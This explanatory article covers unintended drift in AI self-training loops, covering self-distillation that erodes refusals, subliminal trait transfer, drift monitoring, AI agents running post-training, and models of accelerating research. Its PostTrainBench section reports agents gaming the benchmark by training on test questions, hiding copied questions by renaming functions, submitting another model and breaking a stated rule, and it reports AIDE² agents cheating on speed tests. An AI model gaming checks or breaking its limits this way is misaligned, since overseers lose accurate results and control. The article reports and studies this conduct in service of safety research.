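Drift is change that nobody chose in a model's manner, opinions or willingness to help with dangerous requests, accumulating over rounds of training. It can happen because a checker checks only part of what the model writes. If two solutions are both correct, it accepts both, even if one flatters the reader. Training on them then reinforces the flattery along with the problem-solving. Because the model uses the same weights for everything, it can then start flattering people in unrelated conversations. Most benchmarks miss this because they also check only whether answers are right, so the model's scores can rise while it drifts.

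### Why small preferences might grow

Quintin Pope, Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler set out the case for expecting drift in a 2023 forum post, *Supervising AIs Improving AIs*. Their argument has three premises:

1. Models will increasingly select, rewrite or generate the data that trains their successors.
2. A model's small preferences affect what it selects.
3. Training on the selected data strengthens those preferences, so the next model selects in a more one-sided way.

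In one thought experiment, a model cleans up its own training data by removing texts it judges "factually implausible". If the model is slightly biased against a group of people, it finds favourable texts about that group a little less plausible and removes more of those texts. The remaining collection is more hostile to the group than the original, so the next model trained on it is more biased.

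If a model filters a collection of 500 favourable and 500 hostile texts, removing 10% of the favourable ones and 5% of the hostile ones, the hostile share rises to 51.4%. If each later round filters what the last one left, the share reaches 63% after ten rounds, even if the bias stays the same. Developers can prevent this compounding by keeping the original collection and filtering it afresh each round. The hostile share then stays at 51.4% unless the bias grows.

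Pope and colleagues apply the same reasoning to any mild preference, such as a political opinion or a favourite writing style. They also point out that developers train models to satisfy people within a single conversation, which doesn't teach a model to keep its values stable over many rounds of self-training.

The loops in earlier sections fit the first premise. A harmless case at OpenAI supports the second. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors, and use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's launch. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces much of this to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, the reward tended to score answers that mentioned the creatures higher than other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality accounted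 for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

The habit then spread to answers written without the Nerdy instructions, where mentions of goblins rose during training by nearly the same proportion as in answers written with them. Some model-written answers became fine-tuning data, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the data for GPT-5.5. The habit was discovered without a failing test, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar and a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins asked colleagues to count them. OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effect of the reused answers from that of the reward, so it supports the second premise better than the third.

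### Does each round strengthen a trait?

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested the third premise in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. "Idempotent" means that repeating a step changes nothing further. They fine-tuned open models to have one of seven traits, such as flattery, superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity. The model then answered questions, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on the answers and repeated the cycle. Another model scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a rise of at least 15 points in the fourth cycle or later as growth.

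The traits mostly held steady or faded. When the models wrote free-form documents instead of answers, the trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs. Where a trait did grow, a small change in the setup could stop the growth. Superstitious optimism grew in some runs when the researchers had created it with 24 examples, but almost vanished by the sixth cycle when they had used 26. Growth also tended to make the writing less coherent, and one model ended up producing little except lucky emojis.

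By contrast, traits grew reliably with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another. The growth was sometimes extreme, but most answers stayed coherent. In each cycle, the latest model supplied the preferred answers, the original model supplied the rejected ones, and training continued from the latest weights. When each cycle restarted from the original weights instead, the growth almost disappeared.

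This doesn't refute Pope and colleagues, because the runs without growth involved no selection. Each model trained on whatever its predecessor wrote, and a little was lost with each copy. In the DPO runs, training favoured the latest model's answers in every cycle, much as the biased filter favours hostile texts. A trait seems to need both this repeated selection and weights that carry over between cycles to keep growing. Roe and colleagues used small datasets and only 12 test questions per trait, so the results of a company's training could differ.

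The theoretical study *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reached a compatible conclusion. It analysed a loop in which people pick their favourite outputs, the next model trains on those picks, and people's tastes shift towards what they see. If the loop uses no other data, an output with an early advantage eventually takes over. With enough outside data, the loop reaches the same stable outcome wherever it starts.

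### Progressive misalignment

A model can also drift towards behaviour that was in neither its training data nor its instructions. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, found this in self-distillation where the trained model became the next teacher after every update. They used two open models with 14 billion weights each, Qwen3 and Phi-4, and 20 harmful requests that both initially refused or answered safely.

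The extra text in the teacher's prompt was a short cue, either "Excellent" or "I like Owls". Neither is a request for anything harmful, and adding them to a prompt did not make the original models more likely to comply with harmful requests. A third cue, "Do not help with my request", was a control. In the version with the strongest effect, the teacher wrote an answer with the cue in its prompt, and the student learned to match the teacher's word probabilities without seeing the cue.

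The team then tested the models on SORRY-Bench, 440 harmful questions that weren't in the training data. With "Excellent", compliance rose from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 after only 80 weight updates, and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 after only 120. "I like Owls" raised Phi-4's compliance to as much as 89%, while the control cue lowered compliance or left it about the same. When the student wrote the text, as in on-policy distillation, "Excellent" raised compliance to 47–57%. The models' scores in grade-school mathematics and in following instructions didn't fall, so those tests wouldn't have revealed the change.

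The effect depended on the teacher changing. When the researchers kept the original model as the teacher throughout, compliance did not rise, and ordinary fine-tuning on its 20 safe answers lowered it slightly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the cue slightly changes the probabilities of an answer's first few words, where safety training has much of its effect. A fixed teacher would pass on only that one change, while a teacher that had already absorbed it would add the cue's effect again, so the model would keep changing. This can't be the whole explanation, because the cues initially either left the refusal rate unchanged or raised it.

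The team also replaced the fixed cue with comments from a model playing a user. They told it to accept refusals and say only positive things, so it began by praising the refusals. Qwen3's compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 55%. The simulated user would have praised harmful answers too, so nothing discouraged them once they appeared.

The choice of training prompts made a large difference. The table shows compliance on SORRY-Bench after training with "Excellent" when the teacher wrote the text.

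| Training prompts | Phi-4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26% | 31% |
| 20 harmful | 94% | 97% |
| 5 harmful, 15 random harmless | 90% | 72% |
| Harmless, chosen as most likely to cause misalignment | 70% | 83% |
| 20 harmless, chosen as least likely to cause it | 55% | 28% |

In preliminary tests, random harmless prompts alone did not cause misalignment. The researchers needed an algorithm to find harmless prompts that did, by estimating which ones would push the model towards an already misaligned model's answers. Developers are unlikely to put together such a set by accident. But the last row is less reassuring, because Phi-4's compliance doubled even on the prompts the algorithm rated safest.

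The main figures are also close to the worst case, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues chose the point in training where harmful behaviour peaked. They found that point using a separate set of questions and excluded models that had started to produce nonsense. The effect increased with size among Qwen3 models, and the largest, with 32 billion weights, became 64 percentage points more compliant. They tested no larger models and only two model families. They also did not try to teach the models a useful skill, so it is unknown whether safety would also erode when the extra text is a worked solution, as in Sick and colleagues' method.

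### Subliminal learning

The models in those experiments started out safe, but a teacher that already has an unwanted trait can pass it on through data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. A teacher model instructed to love cats continues lists of numbers, and a program discards any output that contains words. A copy of the original model then trains on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy sometimes answers "cat".

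Cloud and colleagues' explanation relies on the teacher and student having the same starting weights. A simplified calculation shows why. Let Δ_T be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J describe how the model's outputs on the training data respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about JΔ_T. One small step of training the student to match them, using squared error, changes its weights by

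Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T,

where η is the step size. It follows that

Δ_T · Δ_S = η ‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0.

So the student's change can't point away from the teacher's, whatever the data is about. A student with different starting weights would have a different J, and the result might not be positive. The calculation doesn't show how far the student moves. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that the original theory covers only a single training step.

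Specialised processes made from one base model automatically meet this condition, as do the teacher and student in self-distillation. If a specialist picked up a bad habit during training, a checker that accepts only correct solutions may fail to filter it out.

Researchers disagree about whether the teacher and student must start from the same weights for a trait to transfer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must, because both models need the same internal links between the trait and patterns in the numbers. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer between small models with different starting weights, but it was much weaker. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than any student in a comparison group did. The median increase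 among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their pre-training text, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the size of the adapter and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights, though Tang and colleagues did find it in a small model trained that way. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. In one test, a student whose teacher favoured wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt used in training. The figure was 12.9% with an empty system prompt, close to the original model's 8.9%.

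Skills can pass between models in this way too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small random network and passed the skill to a student through 11,000 answers to ordinary requests.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) studied the kinds of distillation that self-improvement loops use, but with misaligned teachers. They trained teachers to give harmful answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice. Each teacher then taught a copy of the original model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights, using harmless prompts. The table shows how often the students gave coherent but harmful answers. The original model did so 6.7% of the time and the teachers 83.3%.

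| Training method | Varied harmless prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Distillation on the teacher's text | 71.5% | 31.8% |

For the varied prompts, the researchers had removed harmful answers from the teacher's text. In on-policy distillation, removing harmful answers from the student's text made no difference either. DeepSeek-V4 and Solar Open 2 both use on-policy distillation, so a misaligned specialist could affect the finished model even if every answer in its field looked harmless. The other specialists might counteract it, but this study used one teacher at a time.

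When models only copy each other, the trait tends to fade. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three chains of ten students, each a fresh copy of the same base model trained on its predecessor's number lists. The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer about animals, the first students in 55.6% of answers and the tenth students in 21.1%. The researchers had chosen two of the chains because their teachers produced many usable number lists, so a typical chain might lose the trait sooner.

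### Is data riskier than algorithms?

Pope and colleagues tentatively argued that improving a model through its data is riskier than improving its algorithms. They gave three reasons:

- Behaviour comes mostly from data, while changes to algorithms seem neutral about values.
- In 2023, models could already curate data but were far from human level at AI research.
- Existing alignment methods would probably still work on a new architecture.

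The second reason has weakened as models have taken on more research. The first may hold for architecture, but the post also counts loss functions and other parts of the training procedure as algorithms, and those aren't neutral. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments, models stayed safe when fine-tuned on 20 safe answers, but complied with almost every request after repeated self-distillation on the same requests. In Roe and colleagues' DPO runs, the choice between restarting and continuing from the latest weights largely determined whether traits grew.

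In Askin and colleagues' experiment, however, the data made more difference than the method. Replacing varied prompts with mathematics problems lowered the rate of harmful answers by 32 to 43 points, while changing the method altered it by at most 14 points. The teacher also mattered, since an aligned teacher could make a misaligned student safer even on the kind of data that had misaligned it. The claim that data is riskier therefore seems too simple for a self-improvement loop, where the training procedure also affects what the model writes for the next round.

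### Comparing outputs before and after a round

Most behavioural tests measure one thing, such as toxicity, so somebody has to suspect a problem before testing for it. Pope and colleagues proposed a broader comparison, in which developers would sample many conversations from the model before and after training, group them by topic automatically, and have another model label each group. If 90% of the conversations in a group labelled "positive statements about geese" came from the new version, training has probably made the model more positive about geese. This method might have revealed the goblins before anyone thought to count them.

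Comparing versions of the model on a sample of conversations would miss behaviour that those conversations don't bring out. If something happens in one conversation in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of missing it. Slow changes are also easy to overlook if developers compare each version only with the previous one. A rise of one percentage point in harmful answers could pass for noise each round and still add up to 20 points over 20 rounds. Developers should therefore compare each version with the original too.

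Some traits leave no trace in a model's outputs. Vo and colleagues' tenth-generation students never mentioned owls when tested with an empty system prompt, but their internal activity was shifted in the same direction as that of the owl-loving teachers. Adding a student's shift to the original model's activity made the original model mention owls, even with the empty prompt.

To measure the shift, the researchers needed teachers they knew had the trait, and developers looking for an unknown problem wouldn't have such teachers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) removes this requirement by identifying traits from the change in the student's adapter, without the training data. The method matches that change to directions in the base model that represent particular words, so it would probably work poorly for a trait that no single word describes.

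### Stopping when drift passes a threshold

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, combine several comparisons into one number, the Goal Drift Index:

GDI = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary.

Each part of the index measures how far the current output has moved from the original model's. Because the comparison is always with the original, slow changes add up. "Structure" covers features such as length and layout, and "distribution" compares whole collections of answers. The process stops if the index passes 0.44, if quality seems likely to fall back, or if an answer breaks all of its explicit rules, such as being valid code.

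The team tested the system on 189 tasks with Qwen3-8B. Quality rose by 18.3% in coding, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% in truthfulness, while the average index stayed between 0.32 and 0.36. All 170 rule violations occurred in the truthfulness tasks, and more than half involved made-up claims.

We can learn little from these results about a loop that retrains a model, because the system improved answers by prompting the model again, and the paper describes no training of its weights. Sahoo and colleagues also didn't test the system without its safeguards, so it isn't clear that the safeguards prevented any drift. The paper gives two conflicting figures for the share of tasks that settled on a stable answer, 27.5% and 91.5%.

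The index would miss some important changes. The maximum score for meaning adds only 0.38, so a complete change of meaning can't reach the threshold unless another part of the index changes too. The index also measures change rather than harm, so a new layout can raise it, while a fault the original model already had doesn't affect it. Developers who monitored only coding and mathematics could easily fail to notice that a model had stopped refusing harmful requests.

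### Returning to an earlier version

When developers find drift, they can return to a saved copy of the model, and Sahoo and colleagues recommend keeping one from every cycle. Going back loses whatever the model has learned since that copy was saved. The developers also have to know when the drift began, and if it was slow, the last several copies may all be affected.

An earlier copy can also relearn the trait from the training data, as Vo and colleagues' student models did from lists of numbers, where a word filter wouldn't be enough to remove it. OpenAI had a similar problem. It retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Employees noticed that the new model kept mentioning goblins, and OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress the mentions.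 Developers may therefore need to restore earlier data and rewards along with the weights.

Developers can also keep the newer model and correct it with an aligned teacher. In Askin and colleagues' experiments, this brought misaligned students close to the original model's level of safety, even though the prompts had nothing to do with safety. The teacher could be a frozen copy of the original model, like the copies that MiMo-V2.5 and *Branch and Consolidate* use to limit forgetting, but it would also pass on the original's faults. Developers would still need to test the corrected model under different system prompts, since Vo and colleagues' students appeared to have lost their trait when the system prompt was empty.

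## AI agents that run the training process themselves

In the loops described so far, people make the main decisions before the first round. They choose the roles and the checker, write the training code and decide when to stop. SEAL leaves a few settings to the model, such as how long to train, but people set the procedure in advance. A coding agent can take over much more of this work, because it can search the web for data, write and run training programs, and use the results to decide what to try next.

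Even an ordinary user can have an AI train another model. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes an AI that trained a small language model from scratch after one short request with no instructions about method. When Conitzer asked it to improve the model, it tested various changes, apparently with some success. The small model was far weaker than the AI that trained it, unsurprisingly, given how little computing power an ordinary user gets. Conitzer thinks there is still little direct evidence that an AI could build a much more capable successor on its own.

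An agent doing AI research can improve a model's weights, the software around the model, or the tools that developers use to train the next model. Only a change to the weights is a write-back. Better software improves the results from the same model, and better tools make the next model cheaper to train or more capable without changing the current one.

### Improving the weights: PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do post-training without human help. Each agent got a small base model and had ten hours on one data-centre graphics processor to improve the model's score on a benchmark. It had internet access but was given no training data or starter code. It could use any method, as long as it didn't train on the benchmark's test questions or submit a different model.

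In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had to make a Gemma 3 model better at writing short Python functions. Claude's first attempt used about 203,000 training examples and ran out of time after nearly six hours. It cut the number to 20,000, fixed a missing-file error that had stopped the test from running, and trained again on 30,000 examples. The Gemma model's score rose from 0% to 37.3%. The model fees for running the agent came to $4.62.

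The table gives average scores for four base models. The best agent overall used Claude Opus 4.6. The models' developers post-trained the official versions.

| Test | Base model | Base model with examples in its prompt | Best agent | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Writing Python functions | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
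| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The agent tripled the average score, but on most tests, putting a few worked examples in the prompt worked about as well. Base models often fail these tests because they answer in the wrong format, which a little fine-tuning can fix. The agent did much better only on function calling, where format matters a great deal. On that test, another agent raised a Gemma model's score to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's official version, which also had to be good at many other things.

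Agents have improved since then. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports results for several of the same base models, including Qwen3-4B. An agent using GPT-5.6 Sol raised Qwen3-4B's average score from 4.5% to 36.5%, while the official version scored 44.8%. This is about 79% of the possible gain, compared with 36% across all four models for the best agent in March. The comparison is loose because the base models differ. The newer agent was still weak at creative writing, where its model scored 13.6% and the official version scored 49.2%.

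Some agents cheated, and a judge model flagged 23 runs for training on test material. Opus 4.6, the best performer, accounted for 12 of these in its 84 runs. Some agents loaded the test questions directly, while others copied them into supposedly synthetic data. In one case, Opus 4.6 renamed functions, which hid the copying. Another agent gave up on training and submitted the official model. Rank and colleagues gave the flagged runs the base model's score, so the cheating they detected didn't inflate the results.

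Another agent had noted that it wasn't allowed to use a paid model to write training data. About four and a half hours later, after several failed training attempts, it used one. The researchers suspect that the rule was no longer in the text the agent could see. In the loops described in earlier sections, a solver could exploit a weak checker only through its answers. An agent that runs the whole process can also tamper with the data, the model it submits and sometimes the test itself.

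### Improving the software: AIDE²

AIDE² rewrites the program that surrounds a model, which engineers call a harness. The harness decides which ideas to pursue, what the model sees in its prompt and which result to hand in. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe the system, which their company, Weco AI, had announced in July. It has two nested loops:

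1. An inner agent receives some working code and a score to improve, such as a model's accuracy. It edits the code until it has spent a fixed budget, then hands in one version.
2. A program scores that version on hidden data. The inner agent's grade is its average over all the tasks, g = (1/T) Σ rₜ, where T is the number of tasks and rₜ is the hidden score on task t.
3. An outer agent reads the grades of earlier inner agents and rewrites the best one's code. The new version replaces it only if its grade is higher.

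The inner agent ran on Gemini 3 Flash and the outer agent on Claude Opus 4.7, and neither model's weights changed. Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, exceeding the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

A rewrite can be accepted because of a lucky score, so the team also tested the final agent on four benchmarks not used in the selection. It matched or beat the human-built agent on all four, including one about weather forecasting, which the selection tasks did not cover. Much of the improvement came from better use of the budget. The original agent put its full history in every prompt, while the final one used short summaries, which made prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks.

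The final agent also cheated less. The team had the agents speed up small programs for graphics processors, then checked the gains by using those programs in real training runs. The rate of cheating fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. (The figures at the July announcement were 63% and 34%, according to The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026).) Nobody had selected directly for less cheating. Hidden scores may have helped, because the inner agent gained nothing from tricks that worked only on the visible score.

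A better research agent isn't necessarily better at improving research agents. Srikanth and colleagues ran each side of the swap test mentioned in the first section only three times, which is too few to settle the question.

### Improving the tools: AlphaEvolve

In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), Gemini models propose changes to a program, and an automatic evaluator scores each version. The best versions become the starting points for further changes. One of its targets was a set of routines that multiply large tables of numbers during Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve's versions ran 23% faster on average than the ones experts had designed, which cut Gemini's total training time by about 1%.

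The two figures imply that the routines took up only about a twentieth of the training time. The saving is still valuable on an expensive training run, and a model did help to train its successor. But a 1% saving adds very little to the next model's ability to find further savings, and engineers still had to choose the target and deploy the new code.

Cheating is harder in this kind of work, because a program can compare the new routine's output with the old one's. Even so, the graphics-processor tests of AIDE² show that a routine can be correct and fast in isolation but do little for a real training run. Google avoided that mistake by also measuring the effect on training.

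### How far the laboratories have gone

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this estimate alongside two other measures: how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power.

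The 26% is a share of the work, so it doesn't show how much faster research became. It also relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised Claude on the work it "led". Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people.

Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice of next step matched or beat a human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Choosing the next step is a large part of research, but people had already chosen the research questions for those sessions.

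In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. There is no agreed test for an AI intern, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a system qualifies. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, set a more measurable threshold. It counted self-improvement as critical if AI research became fully automated. One sign of this would be a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

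The best outside estimate of speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain it.

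The estimate is quite uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when the analysis included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. According to Globaia's summary, AI mainly helped researchers and couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the key parts of training by itself, though researchers reported "signs of life".

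The figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI doubling the speed of research. In August, the company said it hadn't reached that speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed it by November.

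### Will each improvement speed up the next?

Doubling the pace once is different from an acceleration that feeds itself. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), an essay on the newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert identified three premises behind the argument for runaway improvement:

1. The loop closes, so models can keep producing better models.
2. Each turn yields more than the last.
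3. Friction stays low, so the process doesn't lose efficiency as it continues.

Lambert accepted that models were becoming central to AI research and expected 2026 to feel like a huge step, but predicted that friction would make progress look more like a straight line than an exponential curve.

Lambert disputed the first premise, arguing that agents are good at improving a single score, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together without making anything worse. Lambert attributed over 90% of the difficulty of post-training to the last 1–3% of performance, especially when a model has to stay good at everything else. PostTrainBench doesn't test this, because each agent improves one model on one benchmark, so the rapid rise in its scores is weaker evidence for the premise than it looks.

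Researchers have begun to train agents to do post-training. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a large supply of post-training tasks for agents to attempt, with the aim of training the skill back into a base model. If this works, the training loop will improve a model's ability to run training loops. But the agents would also need to choose good goals, and neither this project nor PostTrainBench requires this.

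The second premise suffers from diminishing returns, in Lambert's view. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents, but few people could find useful work for 300 every day. Copies of similar models also tend to have similar ideas. The essay illustrates the problem with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design. If AI makes a share p of the work n times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

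speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

If coding takes up half of a research project, making it ten times faster speeds up the project only 1.8 times, and even instant coding would only double the pace. Someone discussing a LessWrong post by METR researcher Thomas Kwa described a similar experience in product development, where the team could test more ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

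One reader replied to Lambert that better models would write better training data, especially in mathematics, and that this would overcome the growing complexity. The experiments in earlier sections give this argument some support where exact checkers exist, but much less in subjects such as writing, where the checker is usually another model with its own biases.

Lambert argued that companies will probably not hand over billions of dollars' worth of computing power to AI agents, so people will keep deciding which projects get it. He calls this a fairly small obstacle, but one that better models won't remove.

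METR's findings are the strongest evidence against the claims about friction and diminishing returns. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) stressed that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop research from accelerating further. The article also says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Cotra wrote that superintelligence could follow within a year if the acceleration compounds.

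Cotra's argument depends heavily on its "if". A doubled pace is compatible with Lambert's forecast of a big step in 2026, and it doesn't show that the next doubling will come sooner. Much of METR's evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where Lambert expected agents to do well. Still, Lambert expected human supervision and similar ideas to limit progress fairly soon, and METR looked inside a leading laboratory without finding an obvious limit for the next year. A quick levelling-off should therefore seem less likely than it did when Lambert's essay appeared.

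### Gain, delay and rising difficulty

Whether acceleration feeds itself depends on how much each improvement helps the next one and how quickly further progress gets harder. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, put these into one number, similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R = χa/σ.

Here a is the gain, or how strongly an improvement in AI's research ability raises later research productivity, and χ is the share of that gain that survives testing, training and release. The third term, σ, measures how quickly research gets harder as AI improves. If R is above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle, while below 1 its effect shrinks from cycle to cycle.

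In Burtsev's main example, capability x runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of current methods. The share χ rises with capability as AI takes on more of the process, following χ = 1/(1 + e^(−10x)). Difficulty rises too, following σ = 2/(1 − x). The table shows R for a gain of a = 3.

| Capability, x | Share that survives, χ | Difficulty, σ | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 2.5 | 1.06 |
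| 0.5 | 99% | 4 | 0.74 |
| 0.8 | almost 100% | 10 | 0.30 |

Improvement sustains itself only for a while. At first, R is below 1 because too much of the gain is lost in testing and release. Later, nearly all of the gain survives, but research has become so hard that R drops below 1 again. A new kind of model or training method could raise the limit on improvement and start another burst.

The delay τ, the time before an improvement starts to help research, limits how quickly a small lead can grow. However fast the research, the lead can grow by a factor of at most R per delay. If R is 1.5, a lead can grow to 2.25 times its size in a year with a six-month delay, but only to 1.5 times with a one-year delay. Extra computing power can't make the lead grow faster than this unless it shortens the delay.

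Burtsev also calculated how long progress would take with different gains and a six-month delay. Capabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 are used purely as illustrative values for human-level AI and superintelligence.

| Gain, a | Years to reach 0.5 | Further years to reach 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

These figures aren't forecasts, because Burtsev chose the 24 years to match expert surveys and nobody has measured the gain or the rise in difficulty. The second row still shows that AI's help can save decades even if R stays below 1 throughout. The last row shows that a strong loop shortens the later stage most, so the early years might give little warning.

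Under this model, the doubled pace that METR reports isn't enough to tell whether improvement at Anthropic is self-sustaining. More researchers or computing power would speed up progress without changing R. METR's view that AI caused most of the acceleration suggests a substantial gain from AI, but finding R also requires knowing how fast the research is getting harder. Researchers would have to compare several development cycles to see whether equal improvements in AI lead to larger or smaller improvements afterwards.

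R for a single laboratory can also be misleading, because laboratories learn from one another. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.8 from their own improvements and gain another 0.3 from the other's. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, but together they have an R of 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1.
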